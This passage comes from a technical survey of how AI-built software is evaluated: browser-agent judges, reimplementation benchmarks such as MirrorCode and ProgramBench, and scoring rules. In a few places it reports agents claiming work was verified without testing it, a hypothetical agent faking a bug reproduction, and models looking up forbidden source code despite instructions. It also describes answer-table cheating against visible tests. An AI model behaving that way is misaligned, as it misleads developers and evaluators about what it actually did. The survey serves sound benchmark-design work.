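GPT-5.3-Codex's score falls from 71.3% to 29.6% when an application needs both email and payments, and the average across all 16 models falls from 34.2% to 13.5%. These outside services probably cause at least some of the difficulty, though only seven of the 50 applications need both, and those seven may be harder in other ways too.

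The test also leaves out webhooks, which are part of what makes payments hard. A webhook is a message that the payment company usually sends to a shop's server when a payment succeeds, so the shop learns about the payment even if the customer closes the browser right after paying. The benchmark's instructions tell the models to skip webhooks and check the payment when the customer returns to the site. An application can therefore pass even though it would miss a payment from a customer who never came back.

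### How the applications failed

The average scores hide large differences between applications. Of the 250 applications that the five best models built, 22 (8.8%) passed every workflow and 32 (12.8%) passed none.

Every application built by the top five models started. Of the 250 applications built by the five weakest models, 35 (14.0%) never started and 183 (73.2%) scored zero, so about four-fifths of those that scored zero started. A health check would have passed many of these, even though users could not complete any workflow in them.

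The team sorted the failed workflows in applications that did start. The examples here are for the booking service:

| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | 46.7% | The page has no way to cancel a booking |
| Sign-up, login or roles | 20.4% | A new user can't log in |
| Wrongly blocked action | 14.8% | Ana can't change her own booking |
| Display or navigation | 6.0% | The link to the calendar goes nowhere |
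| Wrong data or server logic | 1.9% | The service saves the wrong hour |
| Other | 10.2% | |

Many of the wrongly blocked actions came from Supabase's row-level security, rules about which users may read or change each row of a table. The more common problem here was Ana being blocked from something she should have been allowed to do, whereas the equivalent error in BackendForge's booking service would be letting Ben delete Ana's booking.

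Only 1.9% of failures involved wrong data or server logic, but testing through the browser can miss such bugs. If users can't log in, for example, the browser agent never reaches the bugs behind the login page. Some features counted as missing may also exist on the server but have no button that leads to them. The categories describe what went wrong from a user's point of view, so a developer would still have to look for the cause.

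### How well the judge agrees with people

All these results depend on the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To check them, the team chose six specifications and took the applications that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had built for them, 18 in all. Two people from a group of three tested each application by hand, without knowing which model had built it. They marked each of 1,401 steps as a pass or a fail. Four models then did the same through the browser agent:

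| Judge | Average agreement with the three people |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.1% |

The people agreed with each other on 88.6% to 93.6% of steps, depending on the pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with them only slightly less often than they agreed with one another.

GPT-5.2 agreed with people less often than a coin flip would, which is about half the time, so it must have made the same kind of mistake repeatedly. It may have marked many working steps as failed, perhaps because it had trouble operating the browser. It could also have been too lenient, since the agreement figures don't show the direction of its errors.

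GPT-5.2 tied for third as a builder, but its verdicts as a judge would have made the scores almost meaningless, so a model that can build an application isn't necessarily a good judge of one. Judging cost about 9 cents per workflow with GPT-5.2 and $1.48 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At Sonnet's price, testing one model on all 473 workflows would cost about $700, more than the roughly $435 Claude Opus 4.6 spent building the 50 applications.

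The comparison with people covers single steps, but the benchmark scores whole workflows, which have about 11 steps each. If Claude Sonnet 4.5's disagreements with people were spread at random, only about one workflow in five would have none. The disagreements probably cluster, since a judge that wrongly marks a login as failed will also fail the steps after it, and not every disagreement changes a workflow's result. A study comparing judgments of whole workflows would show how much the disagreements affect the scores.

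A Claude model might also grade applications built by other Claude models more leniently. The agreement figures combine the applications from all three builders, so they don't rule this out. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came first anyway, but a small bias could have changed the order of models with similar scores.

### Do models that test their own pages build better ones?

Models can also use a browser while building an application to find mistakes before they submit it, but many don't. In *How to Make Your Coding Agent Check Its Work in the Browser*, Ogbemudia (2026) complains about agents that run the type checker and the tests, report the work as "Implemented and verified", and never open the page.

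In *Vibe Code Bench*, models that used the browser more while building tended to score higher. The correlation across the 16 models was 0.72, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It stayed at 0.72 after the team adjusted for how long the models worked. The number of code edits had almost no correlation with the score (0.09).

With only 16 models, the correlation is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.35 to 0.90, and even this may be too narrow because it treats related models, such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, as independent.

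A correlation also doesn't show that testing caused the better results. Stronger models may write better code and test more, without the testing improving the code. Every model was instructed to open its application in a browser and take screenshots before submitting it. A model that ignored this instruction may have ignored parts of the specification as well, so the number of browser actions could partly measure how well a model follows instructions.

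The team also compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.2 used the browser nearly three times as much (26.4 versus 9.4 actions per application) and scored 53.5%, compared with 37.9% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The team attributes the gap to self-testing. But GPT-5.2 ran at a higher reasoning setting, and in a separate test on 20 applications, the GPT model did better with more reasoning. The reasoning setting could account for part of the gap.

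An experiment in which researchers decide which models get a browser would provide stronger evidence than these comparisons. *Vibe Code Bench* reports a limited experiment of this kind. When the team turned off the models' vision on 20 applications, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, but Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking was hardly affected. Seeing the page evidently helps some models, but the experiment doesn't measure the full benefit of self-testing, because models without vision could still use the browser to read text and click buttons.

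*Code Is the Bridge* (2026), an article from the software consultancy Tag1, compares two Claude Code sessions on the same task, one with a real browser and one without. It argues that an agent is guessing if it can't check its work. That is plausible, but a single pair of sessions could easily differ by chance.

Luu's *agentic testing* describes a larger experiment of this kind, though not with web pages. Agents had to write a program for the compression format Zstandard under 26 sets of instructions. Some sets specified a particular testing method, one included only an instruction to make no mistakes, and one added nothing. The same design would work for browser testing. One group of agents would get a browser and an instruction to use it, another group would get neither, and both would run on the same specifications many times.

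Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the records of 526 failures in *SWE-Marathon* that were the agents' fault. In 524 of them, it found signs that the agent hadn't checked its work well enough. When it had to name one main cause for each failure, it chose poor self-checking in only 21 cases (4.0%). The higher figure is to be expected, since almost any failed program has a fault that some test could have found. The sample also didn't include the Slack copy or the other web products.

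The value of self-testing also depends on how good the agent's tests are. In the BaxBench experiments in the previous section, telling agents to write their own tests helped GPT-5 but hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent testing in a browser could misread its own page, as GPT-5.2 misread the pages it judged.

An agent could even test something other than the application. Suppose a developer asks it to reproduce a bug in which the booking page shows a canceled booking. The agent might write a small separate page that shows a canceled booking, open it in a browser, and report that it has reproduced the bug. Its log would contain browser actions and a convincing screenshot, even though it never tested the real booking page.

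## Comparing generated software with an existing program

A browser test needs a person or a model to decide what a correct page looks like. Command-line tools, which people run by typing commands and which usually output text, are easier to judge if a working program already does the same job. An evaluator can run both programs on the same input and compare the results. This method also works for libraries, collections of functions that other programs call.

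### An old program as the answer key

Suppose a company has an old command-line tool called `roomfee`, which takes the start and end of a booking and prints the price at 20 euros an hour. A model has to write a replacement. The evaluator picks some inputs, runs both versions and compares what they print, their error messages and their exit codes (numbers that tell other programs whether a command succeeded):

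```python
import subprocess

def run(program, args):
    r = subprocess.run([program, *args], capture_output=True, text=True)
    return r.stdout, r.stderr, r.returncode

inputs = [["14:00", "15:30"], ["14:00", "14:00"], ["14:00"],
          ["23:00", "01:00"]]

for args in inputs:
    same = run("original/roomfee", args) == run("generated/roomfee", args)
    print(args, "match" if same else "MISMATCH")
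```

| Input | Original | Generated version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 15:30 | 30.00 | 30.00 | Match |
| 14:00 14:00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Match |
| 14:00 | Error: missing end time | Error: missing end time | Match |
| 23:00 01:00 | -440.00 | 40.00 | Mismatch |

The mismatch comes from a bug in the original, which treats a booking past midnight as lasting minus 22 hours. The generated version gives the right price but fails the test. Guo and colleagues could repair their reference service when it broke the contract, but this method treats the original as correct by definition. That makes sense if the company's accounting software depends on the old output, bugs included, but less sense if the company just wants correct prices.

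The original program gives an expected output for every input the evaluator tries, so nobody has to work out the answers by hand. But the comparison covers only those inputs. If the generated version rounded prices to whole euros, all four rows would look the same, and it would take an input such as a ten-minute booking to reveal the difference. The original also can't supply expected outputs for features it doesn't have. If the company wants the new tool to charge in Swiss francs too, someone has to write those tests.

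### MirrorCode

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR and released in June 2026, applies this method to 25 real programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, compression tools and bioinformatics software. The model can run the original program with any input but can't read its code. It also gets the documentation, some of the tests, and a tool for running its own program on those tests. It has no internet access.

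Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI took them from the original program's test suite and from real data, and used a language model to help write more. To pass a test, the new program must print exactly the same text as the original, including error messages. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the model being evaluated. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test.

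The all-pass rule matters here because a model could write a useless program that stores the answers to the visible tests in a table and still passes about 66% of the tests on average. The evaluator also runs the finished program in a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the original, so a program that calls the original will fail. When Epoch AI instructed agents to cheat, none succeeded against the current set-up.

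At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task* reports that no model could rebuild the most complex programs.

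One of the larger successes was gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a programmer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, but nobody timed a person doing it. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command for changing dates. Most users would consider that a finished tool, but the task counts as unsolved because the all-pass rule gives no partial credit.

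Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard uses different conditions from the paper. It drops the ten small programs and has models write each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Each attempt gets up to 10 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) and seven days. The paper covered all 25 programs, set no time limit, and allowed 1 billion tokens for all but the large programs. Leaving out the small programs should lower the scores and the bigger budget should raise them, so comparing a leaderboard score with one from the paper doesn't show how much models have improved.

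A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter objects that MirrorCode's conditions are ideal, because the model can check any detail against the original program and can build most of the programs one simple function at a time. The first part of the objection seems right, since someone with an idea for a new application has no finished version to check against. MirrorCode therefore tests whether a model can implement a large, exact specification, not whether it can work out what a user wants.

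### The same model, 56% and zero

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar benchmark from Meta with 200 programs, ranging from small utilities to the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The model again gets the documentation and a program it can run but not read. In May 2026, none of nine models passed every test for even one program. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

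Opus 4.7 solved 56% of MirrorCode, so the conditions must matter a great deal, as well as the choice of programs. It spent an average of $3.81 per program on ProgramBench, compared with $251 on gotree. The limits of 1,000 steps and six hours don't seem to explain this, since the model made only 93 calls on average before it stopped. A more likely reason is that every ProgramBench test is hidden, so the model had no score to show that it wasn't finished. DeepSeek V4 Pro likewise did better on BackendForge once a tool reported whether its service passed.

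Hidden tests are fairer here than in SWE-bench because the model can run the original program to see what it prints in any situation. Yang and colleagues also checked all 200 programs and found no tests that used an undocumented option. The model still has to work out which cases to try. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces the company's own 50 tasks based on the same idea, reports that four leading agents used 23% to 34% of their actions to run the original program.

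The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 13, 2026* (2026) reports that by August, Claude Opus 5 had fully rebuilt nine of the programs, including SQLite and FFmpeg, meaning that the new programs passed all the hidden tests. *SpecFirst* (2026) reports that those tests run an average of 79.7% of the original program's lines. For PHP, they run only 61.6%. A copy could therefore pass every test and still lack whatever the untested code does.

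That is normal for software tests. The PHP developers' own tests reach 64.6% by the same measure, and for the compression tool zstd, the generated tests reach 76.3%, slightly more than the developers' 75.1%. Even so, anyone planning to replace SQLite with a generated copy would need much more evidence than a perfect score.

### RAL-Bench and the missing module names

A model can also write its own version without access to the original. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAL-Bench, which takes this approach and was released in February 2026. It is based on 38 public Python projects, such as the web library Requests and the task scheduler Celery. For each one, the model gets a short description in English and must write the whole project in one answer, without running anything.

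Each project has about 11 functional tests, which use it as another program would. Pan and colleagues kept only tests that the original project passes, which removes broken tests but doesn't show that the remaining ones are thorough. To check this, they planted two faults in each project, and the functional tests caught all 76. The faults were probably fairly obvious, because so few tests can't reach much of a project like Pygments, which has about 109,500 lines.

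With the original descriptions, none of the 16 models passed more than 45% of the functional tests. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest average, 43.9%, and GPT-5.2 scored 41.8%. Clarifying the descriptions raised GPT-5.2's score to 49.7%, and simply paraphrasing them raised it to 49.2%. Pan and colleagues call these differences small, but they are about four times the gap between GPT-5.2 and the leading model, and they put GPT-5.2 above 45%.

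The names that tests expect can matter even more. One of the 38 projects is Stegano, a library that hides messages inside pictures. A test of it has to begin with something like this:

```python
from stegano import lsb
picture = lsb.hide("photo.png", "meet at noon")
```

If a model calls its module `hiding` instead of `lsb`, the test fails on the first line, even if the code hides messages correctly. GPT-5.2's pass rate on Stegano was 0.17 with only the description and 0.67 when it also had the expected module names. Pan and colleagues examined the failures and found that most of the improvement came from fixing mismatched names, a problem similar to the renamed booking endpoints.

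This result comes from one project and one model, so the usual effect could be smaller, but it persuaded the team to supply the names for every project. A benchmark that withholds the names can make working software look broken. If other programs already import `stegano.lsb`, though, a library without that name won't work for them, and the evaluator should put the name in the request.

### Why code quality needs its own score

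RAL-Bench also scores five other qualities by comparing each generated project with the original:

| Quality | How the team measures it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | An index of how simple the code's structure is | r / (1 + r), where r is the generated project's index divided by the original's |
| Security | High-risk warnings from a scanner | (original's warnings + 1) / (generated project's warnings + 1), at most 1 |
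| Robustness | About four tests with invalid or extreme inputs | Share of tests passed |
| Speed | Running time on a set of tests | Original's time / generated project's time, at most 1 |
| Resource use | Memory and processor use on a set of tests | Average of the two ratios to the original, each at most 1 |

The combined quality score is 0.36 × maintainability + 0.24 × security + 0.16 × robustness + 0.12 × speed + 0.12 × resource use. The weights follow an earlier survey in which experts ranked maintainability and security highest.

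The formulas have some odd consequences. A project exactly as maintainable as the original gets only 0.5 for maintainability, so a perfect copy of the original would have a combined score of 0.82. An empty project contains no risky code and would get full marks for security. Code with half its features missing may also be simpler, which would help its maintainability score. These are some of the results, in percent:

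| Model | Functional tests | Maintainability | Security | Robustness | Speed | Resource use | Combined quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 43.9 | 31.5 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 43.7 | 41.2 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8 | 33.9 | 92.1 | 77.2 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 36.4 | 34.9 | 97.4 | 78.3 | 42.2 | 38.3 | 58.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.8 | 36.9 | 97.4 | 79.6 | 29.8 | 17.6 | 55.1 |

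GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of these models, has the highest scores for maintainability and robustness and ties for first on security, but its programs pass the fewest functional tests. They may score well on the other measures because they do too little to have many faults. For example, a program that rejects all input will correctly reject invalid input.

Pan and colleagues are right to report functional correctness separately from quality. Averaging the two scores in the table would put GPT-4 Turbo slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview (47.3 to 47.2), even though it passed far fewer functional tests. The average would also count some failures twice, because a project gets zero for speed and for resource use if it fails the tests that measure them. It is better to compare quality only among programs that work, as BaxBench does when it reports how many of the correct services are also secure.

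### RepoZero

*RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has models rebuild libraries in a different programming language, with 400 tasks from Python to JavaScript and 200 from C or C++ to Rust. Each task starts from a test file that calls 1 to 20 of a library's functions. A language model writes inputs for the file, and the original library supplies the outputs. The team runs every input 20 times and discards any that crash or give varying results, which leaves about 40 inputs per task.

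The model gets a description of the functions and four examples with their outputs. It passes if its program prints exactly the same text as the original for every input. The tests call only some of the library's functions, so a model can probably pass without rebuilding the rest. This makes the tasks smaller than the benchmark's references to whole repositories suggest.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best results in May 2026. It passed 51% to 55% of the JavaScript tasks and 45% to 48% of the Rust tasks, depending on the program that connected it to the computer. Across the open models, about 40% of the code that ran gave some wrong output.

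However, exact comparison across languages can fail a program whose calculations are all correct. Python prints the floating-point number one as `1.0` and the Boolean true as `True`, while JavaScript prints `1` and `true`. The generated program must also imitate Python's formatting to pass, and four examples may not cover every case. An evaluator could reduce this problem by comparing numbers as numbers, but would then miss formatting mistakes in programs whose users need the exact text.

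The original program can also help during development. Zhang and colleagues added a testing agent that wrote new inputs, ran them on the original library and reported any differences. After two rounds of corrections, DeepSeek V3.1 passed 43% of the JavaScript tasks, up from 26%. In RAL-Bench, GPT-5.2's functional score fell from 41.8% to 37.7% when the model corrected its projects once using generated tests, with no original to supply the expected results. The two experiments differ in many ways, but they suggest that self-testing helps more when the expected results come from a reliable source.

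### Could the model just remember the original?

All four benchmarks use public programs, so the models may have seen the source code in training, as they had with some SWE-bench fixes. Reproducing thousands of lines from memory is much harder than recalling a short fix, but a model might only need to remember the program's structure or a few difficult parts.

Looking up the code is a separate problem and easier to prevent. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but told them not to look for the source code. A panel of AI judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36% of the programs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, mostly for looking up the code. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are uncertain, but they are high enough to show that telling models not to look isn't enough. The team therefore cut off internet access in the main test.

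Nobody can cut off a model's memory in the same way. The ProgramBench instructions reproduced in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) tell the model to work only from observed behavior, even if it recognizes the program. A model might follow this rule, but an evaluator has no way to check. The benchmarks' other defenses are:

| Benchmark | Defense against recall | What could still get through |
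|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | A check for signs that models have memorized each program | Partial memories that the check misses |
| RepoZero | A different language and no outside packages | Remembered code that the model translates |
| ProgramBench | An instruction, and a separate experiment with a different language | Any remembered code |
| RAL-Bench | No projects from other public coding benchmarks, and no project names in the descriptions | Any remembered code, with module names as a reminder |

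MirrorCode has the best evidence on memorization. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of memorization, and failed on others that did. If memorization were the main reason for success, the results should have been the opposite. Epoch AI concludes that memorization doesn't dominate the results but may contribute to them. It also keeps three of the 25 programs private, which should stop future models from training on those tasks, though not necessarily on the programs' code.

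RepoZero's rule stops a model from copying the original line by line. But models are good at translating code, so one that remembers a Python function can write it in JavaScript. Popular libraries may also have public versions in both languages. The rule makes recall harder, but it doesn't measure how much a model still relies on it.

The language experiment on ProgramBench doesn't settle whether models rely on memory. When Yang and colleagues required a different language from the original's, the two Claude Opus models did worse, as reliance on memory would predict, but the three GPT models improved and the others hardly changed. The comparison is also weakened because the requirement made no difference for at least 36% of the programs. Models had already chosen Python for those programs in the main test, and the originals are in languages such as Rust, Go and C.

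RAL-Bench has the weakest protection against models reproducing the original program from training data, since they write in the same language as the original and are given its module names. The project that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for the Celery task failed when it tried to load `LocalStack` from `celery.utils.threads`, a file the model had never written. The real Celery has a class with that name in that file, so the model may well have reproduced the reference from its training data. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out prior exposure to the original code. Such exposure would raise the scores, so it can't explain why they are so low.

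Vetto argues that a model that has seen a program's code can't necessarily reconstruct that code from the program's behavior. It compares this with the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions about B. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much recall contributed to any particular score.

A more direct test would be to change the original program. For example, an evaluator could alter how a public sorting tool handles ties and blank lines, then record the new behavior. A model that studies the altered program would reproduce the changes, while one that relies on memory would tend to write the original version. Guo and colleagues rewrote the endpoints and rules of their 56 services for much the same reason. This would add little work for a command-line program, since the evaluator already has the source code and has to compile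 it anyway.

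## How test results become a score

The best rebuilt version of gotree passed 2,000 of its 2,001 tests, but MirrorCode counted it as unsolved. A benchmark that reported the share of tests passed would have given it 99.95%. The rule evaluators choose for turning test results into a score can change the score more than the choice of model does.

### Four scores from one set of results

Suppose a model builds three applications, and an evaluator runs 100 tests on them:

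| Application | Tests | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking service | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Forum | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Online shop | 70 | 35 | 50% |

If there are n applications, and application i passes pᵢ of its tᵢ tests, four common scores are:

average over tests = Σpᵢ / Σtᵢ = 63/100 = 63%

average over applications = (1/n) × Σ(pᵢ/tᵢ) = (100% + 90% + 50%) / 3 = 80%

share above a threshold (here 90%) = applications with pᵢ/tᵢ ≥ 0.9 / n = 2/3 = 67%

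all-pass rate = applications with pᵢ = tᵢ / n = 1/3 = 33%

The model's developer could advertise 80% and a critic could quote 33%, and both would be right.

When a score is an average over all tests, a shop with seven times as many tests as a booking service counts seven times as much. Vision2Web, a website-building benchmark used in *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (2026), averages over tests this way. Its full-stack tasks have 28.2 tests each on average, so a site with 56 tests counts about twice as much as one with the average number. *Vibe Code Bench* instead gives every application equal weight.

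A threshold makes small differences look large. If the forum failed one more test, its pass rate would drop to 85% and the share of applications above the threshold would fall from 67% to 33%, but the average pass rate across applications would fall by less than two points.

The choice of rule can also change which model ranks first. A second model that passed 9, 17 and 63 of the same tests would score 89% over tests and 88% over applications, far ahead of the first model on both. But it would rank behind the first model on the number of applications that pass every test, because it would have none and the first model has one. In the six-application study, by contrast, averaging over applications instead of tests would leave the order of Mono2Sls with Sonnet and Claude Code unchanged, raising the former from 66.1% to 68.1% and the latter from 61.2% to 62.1%.

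Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *NL2Repo-Pro*, a benchmark for building large libraries, that a single pass-or-fail verdict on the whole task doesn't show how much of the software works, while a test pass rate can overstate how much works. If 60 of the shop's 70 tests covered only product pages, a shop that couldn't take payments might still pass 86% of them. One solution is to publish several scores. For the same runs, Vetto shows how many programs pass every test, how many almost do, and the average score.

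### Checks that an idle agent would pass

Averages are especially misleading when some of the checks don't test the new work. Chen (2026), in *Take It From Here*, had coding agents take over existing projects and make a requested change. In one version of the experiment, the agents received a correct statement of what the project should do afterwards. The published percentages fit 222 runs, from six combinations of model and agent program on 37 changes each:

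| Check | Runs that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The project builds | 214 | 96.4% |
| The old features still work | 202 | 91.0% |
| The requested change works | 20 | 9.0% |
| Complete delivery | 18 | 8.1% |

An agent that changed nothing would presumably have passed the first two checks every time. The average of the first three rows is about 65%, which would be a misleading score for agents that made the requested change in one run out of eleven.

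### From 98% of test plans to 65% of products

Replit, whose agent builds software for people who don't write code, chooses the models for its platform using a benchmark in which a build must pass every one of its test plans. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes the benchmark, which has 17 web products modeled on widely used software. Each product is built through a series of feature requests, about 14 per product and 241 in total. A browser agent then tests the finished product as a user would. There are 544 test plans, an average of 32 per product.

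In November 2026, the three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. The 98% and 65% may come from different models. No open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) delivered a working product.

Most of the gap is arithmetic. If a model has a 98% chance of passing each plan, and failures are independent, its chance of passing all 32 is:

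0.98³² ≈ 0.52

The best real result was higher, as it would be if failures clustered in the same products. Two percent of 544 plans is about 11 failures. The all-pass rate would be 94% if all 11 were in one of the 17 products, and 35% if each were in a different product. A rate of 65% means 11 products passed every plan, so the other six would share about 11 failures.

Failures cluster partly because one fault, such as a broken login page, can make many plans fail. Mistakes can also spread as a product grows. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) describes 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, in which each step starts from the code that the agent wrote in the previous ones. The best model solved 18.5%, and 38 tasks were not solved by any of the nine models. *Vibe Check* (Vaezipoor) reports that in the first version of ViBench, seven of nine models did worse when extending their own code than when extending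 a clean reference version. Vaezipoor works for Georgian, an investor in Replit that helped build the benchmark.

*Vibe Code Bench* shows the same clustering. Of GPT-5.2's 50 applications, six passed every workflow and nine passed none, so its average of 53.5% doesn't mean that its typical application half worked. GPT-5.2-Codex had one perfect application and 14 that scored zero. Across the benchmark, better models had higher averages mainly because fewer of their applications scored zero.

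An all-pass rate can also rise very quickly. On the eight ViBench 2.0 products that Catasta made public, the share of builds that passed everything went from 3% to 53% across three releases of one model family. With 32 independent plans per product, raising the pass rate on each plan from 90% to 98% would be enough to lift the all-pass rate from 3% to 52%. This four-fifths cut in failures would raise the average by eight points and the all-pass rate by 49.

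Over the same releases, the cost per build fell by more than half. The older model needed about 33 builds to produce one working product, while the newer one needs about two, so the cost per working product fell by a factor of at least 30.

### When the failed step is the one that matters

*Vibe Code Bench* counts a workflow as passed if at least 90% of its steps succeed. Vals AI, the company behind the benchmark, describes a passed workflow as a feature "built to specification". The rule is looser than that, since a booking service that allows double bookings can still pass a ten-step test if only the double-booking step fails.

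The benchmark is designed to tolerate minor errors. It also scores whole workflows so that success in one feature can't hide a broken step in another. This works between workflows, but within a workflow, passing nine easy steps can still hide a failure in the important one.

A note-taking application in the first ViBench shows what such a failure can look like. The test in *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) unlocks the notes with a password, edits one, reloads the page and checks that the application asks for the password again. One generated version asked for it, but another stayed unlocked. If a tester wrote this test as ten steps, the second version could pass nine of them and earn full credit, even though the password no longer protected the notes after a reload.

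The rule also treats short and long workflows differently. A nine-step workflow passes only if every step succeeds, because eight out of nine is below 90%, but a ten-step workflow can pass with one failure. The average is about 11 steps, so many workflows are probably close to this boundary. Suppose an application has a 95% chance of passing each of nine steps, independently. It passes the workflow 63% of the time. If the tester adds a tenth step that always succeeds, such as opening the home page, the same application passes 93% of the time.

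Weighting the steps helps, but a harmful result can still score high. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gives partial credit according to how critical each part of a task is. In one task, an agent has to fix a slow database query. It earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for the fix, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the supplied tests. An agent that fixed the query but damaged the data could still earn 0.80 if the tests missed the damage.

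A safer method is to name the steps that must pass. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark for web pages, marks some criteria as mandatory. An evaluator of the booking service could make the double-booking step mandatory, so that the workflow fails if that step fails but can still pass with a misaligned button.

### The case for tolerance

The best argument for tolerating some failed steps is that judges make mistakes, and a strict rule magnifies them. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of working steps at random, a flawless ten-step workflow would pass a strict rule only 82% of the time, but would pass the 90% rule 98% of the time. This is a concern for *Vibe Code Bench*, whose judge disagreed with people on about 14% of steps.

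The problem grows with the number of checks. If a judge wrongly failed just 1.3% of test plans, a perfect model would score only 65% on products with 32 test plans, the same as the best result on ViBench 2.0. Its average score over individual plans would fall by only 1.3 points. Catasta reports validating the grading protocol to keep the strict score reliable.

Error rates above 1.3% are common elsewhere. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of cases the evaluator had rejected a success, and in 4.7% the task was broken. These agents were using existing software, and many such benchmarks judge them with scripts, so the rates may not apply to generated applications. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't show how many passes were wrong.

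Repeated grading reduces the effect of random mistakes without excusing real faults. If the judge wrongly fails 2% of plans, a perfect product tested with 32 plans passes all of them only 52% of the time. If the judge grades each plan three times and the majority decides, that rises to 96%. Grading then costs three times as much, and repetition won't help if the judge misreads the same button every time. A person has to check some of the verdicts to find such mistakes.

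Regrading only the failures saves money, but it can only raise a score. It can also hide intermittent faults, such as a booking page that sometimes loses a request, because the page may work on the second try. Evaluators who do this should at least recheck a sample of the passes.

### Building and grading more than once

A score can change because the model writes a different application or because the judge grades the same one differently. *Vibe Code Bench* separates the two using six specifications and three models. In the first part of its variance study, each model built each application five times, and the judge graded every build once. In the second, the judge graded one fixed build of each application five times. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which estimate how far an average is likely to be from the one that endless repetition would give:

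| Model | Five new builds | One build graded five times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% ± 3.5 | 37.6% ± 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% ± 4.0 | 51.3% ± 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.7% ± 5.0 | 45.7% ± 3.0 |

For Gemini and GPT-5.2, the developers attribute 92% to 93% of the variance to building, and for Sonnet 4.6, 74%. These shares are slightly too high because the judge also graded each new build, so the spread in the first column includes some grading noise. Removing that noise lowers Sonnet's share to 64% and barely changes the others, so building is still the larger source of variation for all three.

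In the Gemini row, the fixed builds scored almost twice as high as the new ones, although the same model had built both from the same specifications. The most likely explanation is that the fixed builds were better than usual by chance. Grading them five times gave a standard error of only one point, which accurately reflects the grading uncertainty for those six builds. But their score of 37.6% was about 18 points too high as an estimate of how Gemini's builds usually score.

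Luck matters less on the full benchmark, because a score there averages 50 applications. The same amount of luck per application would shift it by about 6 points instead of 18. The published standard errors are calculated as:

standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the application scores and n is 50. GPT-5.2's standard error is 5.1 points, so its application scores vary widely, with an s of about 36 points.

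An evaluator can also use the variance study to decide how to spend a budget. If its standard errors come from comparing the five rounds, luck in building and grading accounts for roughly a third of GPT-5.2's variance, and differences between applications account for the rest. Building each of the 50 applications three times would cut the standard error from 5.1 to about 4.4 points. Building 150 different applications once each would cost about as much and cut it to 2.9. New applications are therefore a better use of money for ranking models, provided someone can write good tests for them.

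The judge can be wrong even when the standard error is small. If it always misses a certain kind of error message, it will do so on all 150 applications, and averaging the results won't reveal the mistake.

### Success on every attempt

Repeated builds of the same application do show something that new applications can't, which is whether a model can be relied on to succeed again. HumanEval's pass@k gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Khanal and colleagues use pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, it can be estimated as:

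pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The result is then averaged over the tasks. Suppose a model builds the booking service ten times and six of the builds pass every test. Its pass@1 is 60%. Its pass@3 is 97%, because three attempts will almost always include one that passes, and its pass^3 is 17%, because all three attempts must pass.

The two names are easy to confuse. Khanal and colleagues quote an older result for GPT-4o on customer-service tasks as 61% pass@1 and 25% "pass@8". The second figure is the rate of success on all eight attempts. Under the HumanEval definition, pass@8 could not be lower than pass@1.

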